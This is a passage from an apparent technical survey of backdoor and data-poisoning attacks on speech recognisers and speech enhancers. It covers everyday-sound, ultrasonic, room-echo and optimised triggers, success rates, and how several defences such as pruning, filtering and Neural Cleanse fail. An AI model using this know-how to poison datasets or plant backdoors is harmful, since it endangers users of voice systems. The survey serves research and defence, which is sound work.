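Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, found signs of this inside backdoored models. They made a two-dimensional plot of the features that reach the final layer for 2,500 clips. Clean clips clustered by word, while poisoned clips formed their own cluster regardless of the word spoken. However, the triggers were altered voices, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

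### Noise made to fit the model

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack on speech models in which the trigger is a burst of artificial noise. The attacker downloads a trained model, has none of its training data, and wants to republish it with a backdoor. The attacker first searches for a sound that strongly activates one of the model's internal neurons, then retrains the later layers so that activating this neuron leads to the attacker's chosen output. To keep the model accurate on normal inputs, the attacker also retrains it on artificial examples, constructed by working backwards from the model's outputs.

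The attack was tested on five models, including a small spoken-word classifier. With the noise added, the backdoored classifier classified "five" as "seven". When the noise took up 5% of the clip's length, the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time and normal accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points. At 15%, the attack always succeeded and normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The process took about seven hours on a laptop, most of it spent constructing the artificial examples.

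The attacker in this scenario cannot freely choose the trigger. When Liu and colleagues tried arbitrary logos as triggers for a face recogniser, the logos affected many neurons slightly and none strongly, and retraining the model to react to them damaged its normal behaviour. An attacker who poisons the data before training starts does not have this limit, because the network learns its features from data that already includes the trigger.

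### Rain, whistles and bird calls

Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, poisoned training data with sounds that nobody would find strange. They assumed an attacker who contributes clips to a crowdsourced dataset and knows nothing about the model later trained on it. They used 22,384 clips of ten words from Speech Commands and two types of classifier. One was a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the grid of features, and the other was an LSTM, which processes the frames in order and keeps a running memory of them.

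The main experiment altered 5% of the training clips, and each trigger lasted the whole one-second clip. It compared three everyday sounds with random noise and with a 21 kHz tone, which is too high for people to hear.

| Trigger | Convolutional network: attack success (%) | Convolutional network: benign accuracy (%) | LSTM: attack success (%) | LSTM: benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 92.82 | – | 92.94 |
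| Rain | 99.22 | 92.24 | 97.74 | 90.78 |
| Whistle | 99.94 | 93.02 | 99.97 | 92.42 |
| Bird call | 99.38 | 92.95 | 96.13 | 91.18 |
| Random noise | 100.00 | 92.68 | 99.98 | 89.98 |
| 21 kHz tone | 14.58 | 90.88 | 2.45 | 89.54 |

Everyday sounds worked almost as well as random noise. Rain reduced the convolutional network's benign accuracy by 0.6 points, which a customer would be unlikely to notice. The whistle seems to have improved that network's accuracy by 0.2 points, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. The LSTM lost 2.2 points with rain, which a careful buyer might question. The three sounds also succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on a second task, identifying foods from the sound of someone eating them.

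Xin and colleagues then varied the attack, using rain on the two command classifiers:

- With 2% of the clips poisoned, the attack success rate was already above 90% on both networks. At 5% it was close to 100%. The LSTM needed more poisoned clips than the convolutional network.
- A tenth of a second of rain gave more than 90% success, and 0.8 seconds gave nearly 100%.
- To test loudness, they multiplied the rain by a factor before adding it to the speech. A factor of 0.1, which cuts the rain's power to a hundredth, still gave more than 85% success, and a factor of 0.8 gave nearly 100%. They do not state how loud the original rain was compared with the speech, so these factors do not translate into signal-to-noise ratios.

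In another version, the attacker leaves the labels correct and adds rain only to clips in which someone says the target word, so a person checking labels against recordings finds nothing wrong. The shortcut explanation predicts that this should be harder. Once the model recognises the word, p_k is close to 1, so (y_k − p_k) is close to zero and the weight of the rain barely grows. Experiments support this prediction. Xin and colleagues had to poison 5% of the clips before success on the convolutional network passed 90%, and the LSTM needed a higher rate. Cai and colleagues had to poison 9% to reach average success rates of 81% and 73% with their two voice triggers, but only 1% to exceed 90% when they changed the labels.

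These rates are higher than they sound. With ten equally common words, 5% of the whole dataset equals half of the target word's clips, and 9% equals 90% of them. Someone who contributes a few recordings to a public collection could not reach these rates, but someone who republishes an altered copy of the whole dataset could.

### From one recording to a real sound

Most of these experiments use one recording of rain and add the same waveform at the start of every poisoned clip, in both training and testing. A 99% success rate therefore shows that the model recognises that waveform in that position, but it doesn't show whether a different recording of rain would have the same effect.

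Xin and colleagues tested more realistic conditions by recording people speaking outdoors in summer while cicadas were calling. They used these recordings as the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was still high. The calls must have varied from one recording to the next, so the model had to learn something more general than a fixed waveform. It is still unclear how well the backdoor would respond to cicadas in another place, recorded through another microphone.

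The trigger's timing also matters, because a real background sound does not start when the speaker does. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, found that their attack became much weaker when the trigger came at a different point in the clip than it had in training. To address this, they shifted the trigger at random in the training examples, so that the model learned to react to it anywhere in the clip.

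All these experiments use small classifiers that choose between a few dozen labels at most, so they say little about free transcription.

### When the sound can occur by chance

If the trigger is random noise or an ultrasonic tone, somebody has to play it, and that person may get caught. Nobody has to play the sound of rain, so the attacker can be far away. Xin and colleagues consider this the greater danger, because rain can activate the backdoor while an ordinary user is speaking.

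The attacker pays for this by losing control of the timing and the victim. A rain trigger would suit someone who wants voice-controlled cars to misbehave on wet days. It would be a poor choice for a burglar who needs one door to open at three in the morning. (A room's echo, which the next section discusses, gives the attacker more control over where the backdoor works.)

A common trigger also risks exposing itself. If a sound occurs in a share q of ordinary recordings and a tester collects n of them, the chance that at least one contains the sound is

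1 − (1 − q)^n

A test set of 300 recordings has a 95% chance of including a sound that occurs in 1% of recordings, but a 3% chance of including one that occurs once in 10,000. Xin and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which rain and whistles activate the backdoor easily but make it easier to discover, while thunder does the opposite. Even when the test set includes the trigger, the tester may overlook its effect. A classifier with 92% accuracy makes about 24 mistakes on 300 clips, and three more in clips with rain would be easy to miss unless someone sorted the errors by background.

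How often a backdoor goes off by accident depends on how general its trigger is. A backdoor that responds only to one recording of rain will almost never go off by accident, so the attacker has to play the recording. But if anything like rain can set it off, it will go off often, perhaps even for running taps and frying pans, and users will complain. Xin and colleagues did not measure how often similar sounds set off the backdoor, which is what an attacker or a defender would most want to know.

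Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed the attack in "Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks" (2022) to be activated by chance. *Evil Operation* (2023), which presents a different audio backdoor, describes how environmental sounds can activate the opportunistic attack. Cai and colleagues reran this attack for comparison on four classifiers, with ten and with thirty words. They poisoned only 1% of the clips, and it succeeded 99.2% to 100% of the time, more often than any of the five other attacks they tried. It lowered accuracy on clips without the trigger by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

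They also asked ten people whether five clips from each attack sounded natural, and nobody accepted any of the clips from the opportunistic attack. The listeners heard isolated clips with a distinct sound added, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that everyday sounds go unnoticed. Someone in a kitchen with a window open might well ignore the same sound. The result is better evidence about people who inspect a dataset than about people who use the finished product.

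### Background music and the acoustic model

In *TrojanModel*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2023) attacked a speech-to-text recogniser. The attacker changes the acoustic model, whose probabilities determine the transcript, and the trigger can be a piece of music playing in the background.

The attacker needs access to the model file but does not have to retrain the model, which saves a lot of computing when the recogniser is large. The shortcut explanation does not apply here in its simple form, because the attacker builds the connection between the music and the label, and the target model never trains on data that pairs them.

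*TrojanModel* reports high attack success rates and a negligible effect on normal performance. The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the audio and a microphone picked it up. Zong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Examples and Trojan Attacks in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2023), explains why the attack uses music. An adversarial example that still works when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone needs changes so large that people hear them as noise and become suspicious. Music can be just as loud without seeming odd, but an unmodified recogniser would not respond to it as the attacker wants, so the attacker has to change the recogniser first.

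*Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) later linked environmental sounds to whole phrases in Whisper. A section below covers this attack alongside large pretrained models.

### Sounds too high to hear

An attacker can choose a sound that people cannot hear instead of one that they ignore. Koffas, Xu and colleagues used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, in *Can You Hear It?* (2022). They tested it on two convolutional networks and an LSTM, using sets of ten and thirty command words.

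With a pulse of only 20 milliseconds, 200 poisoned clips were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time on both convolutional networks. With longer pulses, only 80 clips were needed, which was 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for thirty. Splitting the tone into five short pulses spread over the clip often worked better than one continuous pulse. On the smaller convolutional network, the tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, because it overlapped with the speech there. The LSTM was harder to attack. Its attention layer, which weights the parts of the clip by importance, still gave no special weight to the short pulse after training with 200 poisoned clips.

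A 21 kHz tone is difficult to use as a trigger because a recording can only represent frequencies up to half the rate at which the device samples the sound. At 16,000 samples a second the limit is 8 kHz, and a 21 kHz tone needs a rate above 42,000. The Speech Commands dataset uses 16,000, so Koffas and colleagues first converted all of it to 44,100. They acknowledge that speech recognisers usually work at 16,000, although some public transcription services accept higher rates.

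Xin and colleagues left the command clips at their normal sampling rate, and the same tone then succeeded only 14.58% of the time on the convolutional network and 2.45% on the LSTM. On the eating sounds, which evidently had a higher rate, it succeeded 99.79% of the time. The paper's description of its data swaps the two sampling rates. The failed attack still lowered the LSTM's benign accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the rain did. That makes sense if the tone had largely vanished from the recordings, because the model would then have been learning from mislabeled clips with nothing in the sound to explain the labels.

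Koffas and colleagues also installed a backdoored model on an Android phone and played a one-second tone from a laptop and from a home cinema system. In a silent room, the home cinema system triggered the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away. The laptop worked reliably only when the phone was right beside it. When someone spoke at a normal volume, the tone was too weak to change the result, so an attacker could make the phone report a command when nobody was speaking but could not reliably replace a spoken one.

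### Sounds below the noise floor

Zhang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by hiding the trigger in the same frequencies as speech, from 0 to 8 kHz, and making it quieter than the background noise that every room and microphone has. Their method treats the spectrogram as a picture and breaks it into patterns of ripples. It measures how strongly a model's output changes when each ripple becomes slightly stronger, selects the most influential ones, and turns them into a very faint sound. The attacker can use a different model from the victim's for this, and the success rate on spoken commands was still at least 93% when the two differed.

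In digital tests with 5% of the clips poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on spoken commands and lowered benign accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The success rate fell to between 41% and 50% in real rooms, where a loudspeaker played clips that already contained the trigger. Adding simulated room echo to the trigger during training raised the rate to between 80% and 91%.

In the most realistic test, three people spoke commands while a loudspeaker played the trigger. The attack succeeded in 35% to 41% of attempts without simulated echo and 65% to 72% with it. When the attacker also controlled the training process, the success rate was 73% to 76%, falling to 63% to 67% when a second loudspeaker played white noise at 55 decibels. These rates are well below the 99% in the digital tests, but they would be enough for an attacker who can try twice.

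In these rooms, the trigger from the poisoned-data attack was 3.5 dB quieter than the background noise, so it had less than half the noise's power. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that people cannot hear the trigger, but they report no listening test.

### Changing the voice itself

Some triggers involve no added background. Cai and colleagues raised the pitch of the whole voice by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33 and so moves a voice at 120 Hz to 160 Hz. They then inserted a short, high beep at the loudest moment of the clip, where the speech masks it. With 1% of the clips poisoned, the attack succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time on ten words, depending on the classifier. The change of pitch accounted for most of this success. Without the beep, a rise of five semitones succeeded between 73% and 86% of the time, but a rise of one semitone, which is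 within the everyday variation of a voice, succeeded only between 5% and 38% of the time.

Their second attack used software to convert the speaker's voice into another person's, and it succeeded between 92% and 100% of the time. When played through a loudspeaker half a metre from a smartphone, the converted voice still worked 80% of the time on average, but the raised pitch worked only 53% of the time. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the equipment, which may not have captured the high beep.

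Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), let the loudness or the frequency of the voice waver slowly. For loudness, they multiply the recording by

A(t) = a + b · sin(2πnt / T)

where T is the length of the recording, n is the number of cycles, a is the average level and b is the depth of the variation. With three cycles and a multiplier that moves between 0.3 and 2.0, the voice swings over a range of 16 dB. The success rate was at least 94.8% with wavering loudness and 97.1% with wavering frequency, and both stayed above 80% on average through a loudspeaker. However, these attacks target speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. Nobody can assume from this that the same wavering would change which word a speech recogniser hears, since a word recogniser has good reason to ignore changes in loudness.

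Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* that software can automatically detect changes in pitch and voice, and that added noise degrades the speech. They propose altering the rhythm of the speech instead.

### Which triggers would anyone notice?

The listening results below come from two small tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Ten people listened to the first set of attacks and thirty listened to the modulation attacks.

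| Trigger | What people notice | Effect of sampling rates and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound | Clearly audible; 0% of clips from the opportunistic attack sounded natural | Works at 16,000 samples a second |
| 21 kHz tone | 100% sounded natural; a faint click at high volume; visible in a spectrogram | Needs more than 42,000 samples a second; a low-pass filter removes it |
| Sound below the noise floor | Quieter than the room noise; no listening test | Works at 16,000; success stayed above 96% after median filtering |
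| Raised pitch with a beep | 98% sounded natural | Works at 16,000; without the beep, success was still 65% |
| Converted voice | 100% sounded natural | Works at 16,000; removing high or low tones has little effect |
| Wavering loudness or frequency | 97% and 91% sounded natural | No filter tests; speaker recognition only |

A low-pass filter removes everything above a certain frequency, and a median filter replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbours, which removes short spikes. Cai and colleagues got the 65% figure by testing an existing backdoored model without the beep.

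The 100% for the ultrasonic tone is a little misleading. People judged the clips natural because they could not hear the tone, but it shows up on a spectrogram as a bright line where speech has almost no energy. Although this trigger is among the hardest to hear, it is the easiest of these to stop, because a recogniser that works at 16,000 samples a second discards the tone automatically.

Everybody can hear rain, but its energy overlaps with that of speech, so no simple filter can remove the rain and keep the speech. Rain also does not look out of place in a training set. A developer who uses noise-augmented training will have thousands of clips of speech in the rain, and a poisoned clip differs from them only in its label. If the attacker keeps the labels correct, the only trace is that rain accompanies one word far more often than the others.

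## Can the methods that give noise robustness carry a trigger?

When developers add noise to training clips, an attacker's altered clips can go unnoticed among them. Attackers can also use the simulations from this kind of training to make a trigger work in a real room, or plant a backdoor in the noise remover that processes audio before it reaches the recogniser.

### What a room does to a trigger

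Researchers often test a backdoor by adding the trigger to an audio file and passing the file straight to the model. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), which uses clicks as triggers, does this and leaves recording in a real room to future work. In one experiment, it randomly varies the click's loudness by up to 3 dB either way, because an attacker would struggle to keep it exact.

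A room changes more than the loudness. If a person says x while a loudspeaker plays the trigger δ, the microphone receives

received = h₁ * x + h₂ * δ + n

where h₁ and h₂ are the echo patterns from the person and from the loudspeaker, and n is the noise in the room. The model learned to react to δ, but what arrives is h₂ * δ, a smeared copy with noise on top. A trigger that worked on nearly every file may then fail.

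Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with TrojanRoom, an attack in which the room's echo is the trigger. The room turns the attacker's voice x into h * x, and the model was trained on poisoned clips with nearly the same h. Yao and colleagues mention earlier attacks that also used reverberation, but as a digital music effect that someone has to apply to a recording.

### Planting the echo of a room

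To check that a model can learn such a trigger, Chen and colleagues first measured a real echo. They played a sweep from 20 Hz to 20 kHz in a meeting room and calculated the impulse response from the recording. They then convolved 10% of the training clips with it, gave those clips the target label, and trained a command classifier and a speaker recogniser. When they played test clips from 1.5 metres away in the same room, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on both models.

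The clips for measuring benign accuracy came from a loudspeaker 20 centimetres from the microphone, where the direct sound is much louder than the echo. With this simple version of the attack, an ordinary user speaking from across the room would set off the backdoor as easily as the attacker, and the attacker can't play loud sweeps in someone else's room. The full attack deals with both problems.

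Instead of measuring the echo, the attacker estimates it from things a visitor could see. These are the room's dimensions, the materials of its surfaces, the position of the device and the place from which the attacker will speak. Published tables list how much sound each material absorbs. Eyring's formula then estimates the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to lose 60 dB:

RT60 = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − α))

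V is the volume of the room, S is the total area of its surfaces, c is the speed of sound and α is the average fraction of sound the surfaces absorb. A room of 6 by 5 by 2.7 metres with hard surfaces (α = 0.1) has a reverberation time of about 1.04 seconds. Carpets and curtains that raise α to 0.3 reduce the reverberation time to 0.31 seconds. In the five rooms Chen and colleagues used, the estimates were within 0.06 seconds of the measured times.

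A neural network trained on about 58,000 impulse responses turns these details into a synthetic echo. It also takes a random input, so the attacker can make many slightly different echoes for one room instead of using the same one in every poisoned clip. The quality of the result depended on the room's length and width, the horizontal positions of the speaker and device, and the reverberation time, but changed little with the height of the room, speaker or device.

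The attacker then ties the echo to one word. Suppose the target command is "go" and the attacker picks "tree", which the device does not accept as a command. The attacker convolves clips of "tree" with the synthetic echoes and labels them "go". The other clips get real echoes from other rooms and keep their correct labels. After training, the model should output "go" when someone says "tree" in the target room. Other users have no reason to say "tree" to the device. For speaker recognition, the attacker uses their own voice instead of a chosen word, and the model mistakes them for somebody else.

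### How well the echo works

Chen and colleagues attacked three command classifiers and three speaker recognisers in five rooms, the smallest about 3.5 by 3.2 metres and the largest 9.4 by 7.2. They poisoned 10% of the data, and a loudspeaker stood in for the attacker. These are the averages for ten commands and 100 speakers:

| System | Task | Accuracy of clean model (%) | Benign accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
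|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Commands | 83.61 | 81.52 | 93.23 |
| Att-RNN | Commands | 91.50 | 88.85 | 94.50 |
| BC-ResNet | Commands | 92.96 | 90.47 | 92.85 |
| X-Vector | Speakers | 92.95 | 94.49 | 97.41 |
| DeepSpeaker | Speakers | 97.28 | 96.57 | 100.00 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speakers | 91.88 | 90.93 | 100.00 |

With 35 commands the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 98.5% of the time, and with 250 speakers it always succeeded. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points throughout. However, the attack needs a lot of poisoned data. It worked well only when the poisoning rate reached about 6% for commands and 5% for speakers.

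Chen and colleagues also rebuilt four earlier attacks and played their triggers in the same rooms. In a separate test, they asked 30 volunteers to pick out the poisoned clips from a set of 20, five of which were clean.

| Trigger | Result over the air | Poisoned clips that volunteers picked out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz tone | Success fell sharply | 76.66 |
| 21 kHz tone | Success fell sharply | 49.54 |
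| Background noise | Success held up, but benign accuracy fell on two systems | 86.66 |
| Optimised noise | Success between 35% and 98% | 74.39 |
| Room echo | Success between 92% and 100% | 21.67 |

The echo did best in this comparison, but two of the rival attacks worked better in their designers' own tests than they did here. Koffas and colleagues made their 21 kHz tone work on a phone, but most of the systems in this comparison discard everything above 8 kHz. The optimised noise comes from an attack, described below, whose designers report more than 99% success in physical tests.

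The listening test is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many clean clips the volunteers picked out by mistake. If the volunteers picked out a fifth of the clean clips, they could not hear the echo trigger. They also picked out half of the clips with a tone that people cannot hear, which is odd. The spectrograms show that the added tones and noise made the clips longer, and the volunteers may have noticed the extra length.

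More importantly, the volunteers judged only the sound. In a poisoned training set, a clip of someone saying "tree" would be labelled "go", and a person who compared the clip with its label would find the mistake however natural the echo sounded.

### When the room changes

The attack depends on the echo being similar to the echo in the training data. Chen and colleagues moved the loudspeaker to 41 places in one room, and success on commands was above 85% at 39 of them, including places more than five metres from the microphone. Success fell to 63.4% right beside the microphone, where there is little echo. Adding or removing chairs had little effect, and people walking around lowered success slightly. Moving the desks or rearranging the whole room lowered it a great deal.

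They then simulated the attack in ten rooms, grouped into five pairs with similar dimensions and materials. On commands, a backdoor for one room succeeded 89.0% to 97.5% of the time in that room, 36.7% to 68.8% in the similar room and 2.2% to 42.5% in the rest, so an attacker has to choose the room before training. Someone who says the chosen word in an unrelated room will still sometimes get the attacker's command. A tester might notice this if the tests include some echo and words outside the command set.

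The attack was less reliable with real people speaking than with the loudspeaker. Five volunteers each spoke 200 short commands and 50 longer sentences from 1.5 metres away. Average success ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% on commands and from 85.71% to 100% on speaker recognition. An attacker could repeat a failed command, but 43.39% is far below the 92% in the main test.

### Attempts to remove the echo trigger

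Chen and colleagues tried a range of defences on one command classifier and one speaker recogniser:

- Cutting the audio down to a band from 0.5 to 3 kHz left the success rate above 75% on commands and 99% on speakers. Lower sampling rates and coarser sample values weakened the attack, but benign accuracy fell with it. Converting the audio to mel bands and back left 73.25% success on commands.
- Pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean speech, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. Removing up to 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed success or benign accuracy. With retraining afterwards, both stayed high until no neurons were left in that layer, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons.
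- A statistical filter that discards the 15% of the target label's clips with the most unusual internal features caught 1.2% of the poisoned clips for commands and 18.9% for speakers.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small added pattern that turns inputs into one label. It could not reconstruct the echo, because an echo is not an added pattern. When Chen and colleagues had it search for added noise instead, the backdoored model got an anomaly score of 1.94, just under the alarm threshold of 2.
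- Two detectors that check whether a voice comes from a live person or a loudspeaker had error rates of 42.34% and 39.35%, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker is a live person, so there is little for them to detect.

Used as a defense, echo cancellation greatly reduced attack success and left benign accuracy steady when the harmless speech came from close by and the attacker's from farther away. When both voices came from farther away, it lowered benign accuracy as well as attack success. The method also needs a reference copy of the signal before the echo. A device has that copy for sound from its own loudspeaker, but here it would need the attacker's voice before it reached the room, which nobody has. Chen and colleagues did not test speech enhancement that estimates and removes echo without a reference.

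### Who controls the augmentation?

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can only alter training data, but in their experiments they poison the data during augmentation, giving clips of "tree" the target room's echo and other clips different echoes. If an attacker instead publishes clips that already contain the echo, a developer may augment them again, adding a second echo. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor still forms in that case. The attack therefore suits an employee who runs the augmentation, or someone who publishes a dataset of already augmented speech.

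An attacker could also plant a trigger through the augmentation program, which developers often take from an outside library. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three malicious augmentation routines for image recognition, each of which planted a backdoor even though the original dataset was clean. The same should be possible in audio, since a routine that mixes in noise already has access to every clip, and a few lines of code could make it add one particular sound to clips of one particular word.

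An attacker probably couldn't plant a backdoor just by tampering with a library of echoes or noises. Suppose an attacker adds the target room's echo to a public collection of impulse responses. The developer's program picks echoes at random and leaves the labels unchanged, so this echo is applied to all words in their usual proportions, always with the correct label. The echo then doesn't help predict any word, so training doesn't reward the model for reacting to it. A backdoor requires tying the sound to a label, and to do that the attacker has to control the labels, the recordings of one word, or the program that decides which clip gets which sound.

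### Training a trigger to survive playback

An attacker can prepare a trigger sound for real rooms the way developers prepare a recogniser, by simulating many rooms and noises in advance. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, optimised a trigger and a model together. They placed the trigger at random points in the training clips, simulated the distortion from playing it through the air, and shaped it to resemble an everyday background sound. They report an average success rate of over 99% in command and speaker recognition, in both digital and physical tests.

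In this approach, the attacker has to run the training, as a company that trains models for others would, because the trigger and the model change together. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a similar result with much less access. Their attacker can alter recordings of the target word but cannot see the model or the recordings of other words, and leaves all labels correct.

The attack has three steps:

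1. The attacker collects recordings of other words, adds the target word's clips and trains a substitute model on them. In the main test on Speech Commands, the developer's model recognises ten words and the attacker has 25 different ones.
2. The attacker searches for a short, quiet sound δ that makes the substitute model output the target word t, wherever the sound falls in the clip and whatever the background noise.
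3. The attacker adds this sound at random points to recordings of the target word and publishes the dataset.

The second step solves

minimise over δ: sum over (x, y), τ, w of L( F_s( x + δ at time τ, + w ), t )

where F_s is the substitute model and w is a noise drawn from a library of 100 recordings. The sum runs over noises, as it does in noise-augmented training, but the attacker adjusts the sound instead of the model. Even the volume control is the same. Lan and colleagues scale the trigger to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio with the formula that developers use to mix in rain. The default was 30 dB, which gives the trigger a thousandth of the power of the speech.

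The search is also why the attack can work with correct labels. A model learns little from rain added to correctly labeled clips, as explained above, but it can more easily link a sound to the target word if that sound already pushes a similar model towards the word. In digital tests on Speech Commands, the attack succeeded 99.83% of the time, and benign accuracy was 97.24%, against 97.15% for a clean model. A whistle used as the trigger succeeded 36.17% of the time when its position in the training clips was fixed and 56.65% when its position varied.

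By default, Lan and colleagues altered 70% of the target word's clips, or roughly 7% of a dataset with ten words. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time at much lower rates, the lowest they tried being 10% of those clips. It also worked 89.05% of the time on longer phrases such as "put on the music". It does not apply to free transcription, which they say would take far more computing.

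### Does simulated noise really help the attacker?

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of noise by running the attack with and without it. In the version with noise, the attacker adds it both while searching for the trigger and to the poisoned clips. In a laboratory, with the loudspeaker one metre from the microphone, adding noise raised attack success by 8.06 percentage points and benign accuracy by 7.41 points. They found the same pattern at other distances and in a restaurant.

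The gain in benign accuracy is a problem for developers, who might prefer the poisoned dataset if they choose between datasets by testing accuracy in noise. The attacker's noise provides some noise augmentation, so the poisoned dataset produces a better recogniser for noisy places than the same attack would without the noise.

The comparison is good evidence that simulated noise makes a trigger more robust, although it covers only short commands in two places. Such a trigger still works less often in louder noise. At one metre, Lan and colleagues' attack succeeded 82.67% of the time in the laboratory, where the background was about 38 dB, and 63.56% of the time in the restaurant, where it was about 50 dB. Benign accuracy fell from 94.81% to 72.69%. The noise itself, rather than the trigger, may have caused some of the restaurant successes. The attacker had added noise only to the target word's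 clips, so the model could have learned to associate noise in general with that word. Counting how often restaurant noise alone produced the target word would settle this.

Six people spoke live in the laboratory while a phone played the trigger from a metre away, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each speaker. The trigger was also hard to notice. Twenty listeners judged 68% of the poisoned clips to be clean, compared with 78.4% of the clean clips and fewer than 20% of the clips with whistles.

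Pruning and STRIP both worked against the whistle but not against this trigger. STRIP is a defence that mixes other recordings into the input and raises an alarm if the output does not change. Beatrix, which compares internal features of the model, detected the attack on a set of Persian football words but not on Speech Commands.

Some triggers need no hardening because they are part of the voice. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in a mid-sized Whisper model that suppresses the transcript when a particular person, the actor Judi Dench, is speaking. It worked on 90.2% of clean recordings, 81.4% with added noise at 10 dB and 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the audio to the frequencies of a telephone line cut the rate to 53.2%, perhaps because some of what identifies the voice lies outside that range. Results varied widely between training runs. The distortions were added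 in software, which is a milder test than the ones above because the audio was not played in a room.

The three attacks that tackle playback directly differ most in what the attacker has to control:

| Attack | Access during training | Needed during use | Success with live speech or playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The model, its training and the whole dataset | A loudspeaker near the device | Over 99% in their own tests; 35% to 98% in Chen and colleagues' rerun |
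| Lan and colleagues | Recordings of the target word; labels stay correct | A loudspeaker near the device | Over 79% on live commands in a quiet room |
| Chen and colleagues | Recordings and labels of one word or speaker, and control over which clips get which echo | Entry to one room and knowledge of its layout; no equipment | 43% to 95% on live commands |

Lan and colleagues' version seems the most worrying for anyone who uses public data, because checking the labels would not expose it. Chen and colleagues' attack is harder to prepare but leaves no device behind.

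### A backdoor in the noise remover

A speech enhancement network learns from pairs of recordings, a noisy one as the input and its clean original as the desired output. Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026), in *Ouroboros*, changed a tenth of these pairs. They put the clean recording where the noisy one should be and silence where the clean one should be:

ordinary pair: noisy speech → clean speech

poisoned pair: clean speech → silence

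The enhancement network learns to clean up noisy speech and to erase speech that is already clean. The trigger is the lack of noise, so nobody has to play a sound to activate it. In a quiet room, the network passes no speech to the recogniser.

Zhou and colleagues poisoned the pairs with the least noise, since the network learns least about removing noise from those. On one network, CMGAN, this raised the success rate from 76.33% with randomly chosen pairs to 99.39%. Across four networks and two datasets, the success rate was between 99.27% and 100%, and the quality score PESQ on noisy speech changed by at most about 2%. On CMGAN, the success rate was already high when they poisoned only 2% of the pairs.

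Another test used 60 voices recorded with a phone in a quiet room. One backdoored network, FlowSE, turned all 60 recordings into silence, and another, MP-SENet, did so for 96.7% of them.

In a second version, the network replaces clean speech with the spoken phrase "this is a test". Whisper transcribed the output as exactly that phrase 84.15% of the time for CMGAN and 46.24% for FlowSE. The difference may be because the synthetic voice in the FlowSE training data was of poorer quality. Nobody had tampered with Whisper, so a developer who examined only the recogniser would find nothing wrong.

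The attack that Zhou and colleagues call stealthy could pass a test that uses only noisy speech, but a single clean recording would expose it, as would the first customer to use the system in a quiet room. Developers have good reason to test on clean speech anyway, because enhancers can damage it even without an attacker, as Chondhekar and colleagues found with medical recordings. The attacker also can't control when the backdoor activates or who is speaking, so it works better for sabotage than for issuing a secret command. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much noise it takes to keep the backdoor from activating, which would show how many ordinary rooms are quiet enough to trigger it.

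Filters gave little protection. The best of the four reduced the attack's success rate to 44.42%, and a low-pass filter left it at 99.88% while cutting the quality score by 15%. Retraining with 20% clean data left the success rate between 84.70% and 100%. "Clean" here means unpoisoned, so the data presumably consisted of ordinary pairs with noisy inputs, which do not correct the model's response to noise-free speech. Adding pairs in which noise-free speech should come out unchanged would train the model directly against the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, and it would take little effort to test.

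### Robustness or unchecked data?

To see whether an attack exploits robustness itself, one can ask what the attacker would lose if the developer stopped using the robustness method.

In a dataset of otherwise dry recordings, software that measures reverberation could easily find TrojanRoom's few thousand echoing clips of one word. The attack might also be less precise without correctly labeled echoes from other rooms, which probably help the model link the false label to only one room. The meeting-room experiment suggests that the trigger would still work. The attack therefore exploits a robustness method, but it also needs somebody to accept false labels. It depends on incomplete robustness too, since a recogniser that gave the same output in every room could not have this backdoor.

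A developer who doesn't use noise-augmented training would be just as exposed to the attacks described by Shi and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues. The attackers supply their own simulated noise or echo, and they get in through outsourced training in one case and a public dataset in the other.

The attack in *Ouroboros* requires a speech enhancer, so a developer who relies only on noise-augmented training avoids it. But the backdoor gets in because nobody checks the training data and the tests use only noisy speech. The same method could work on other networks that learn to turn one recording into another.

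Only TrojanRoom depends on the developer's own use of augmentation, and we cannot tell from its experiments how much augmentation helps the attack. Chen and colleagues used augmentation in all their main tests, so they did not test the full attack without it. Lan and colleagues compared training with and without noise, but the attacker added that noise, and only to the target word's clips.

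## Are large pretrained speech models exposed too?

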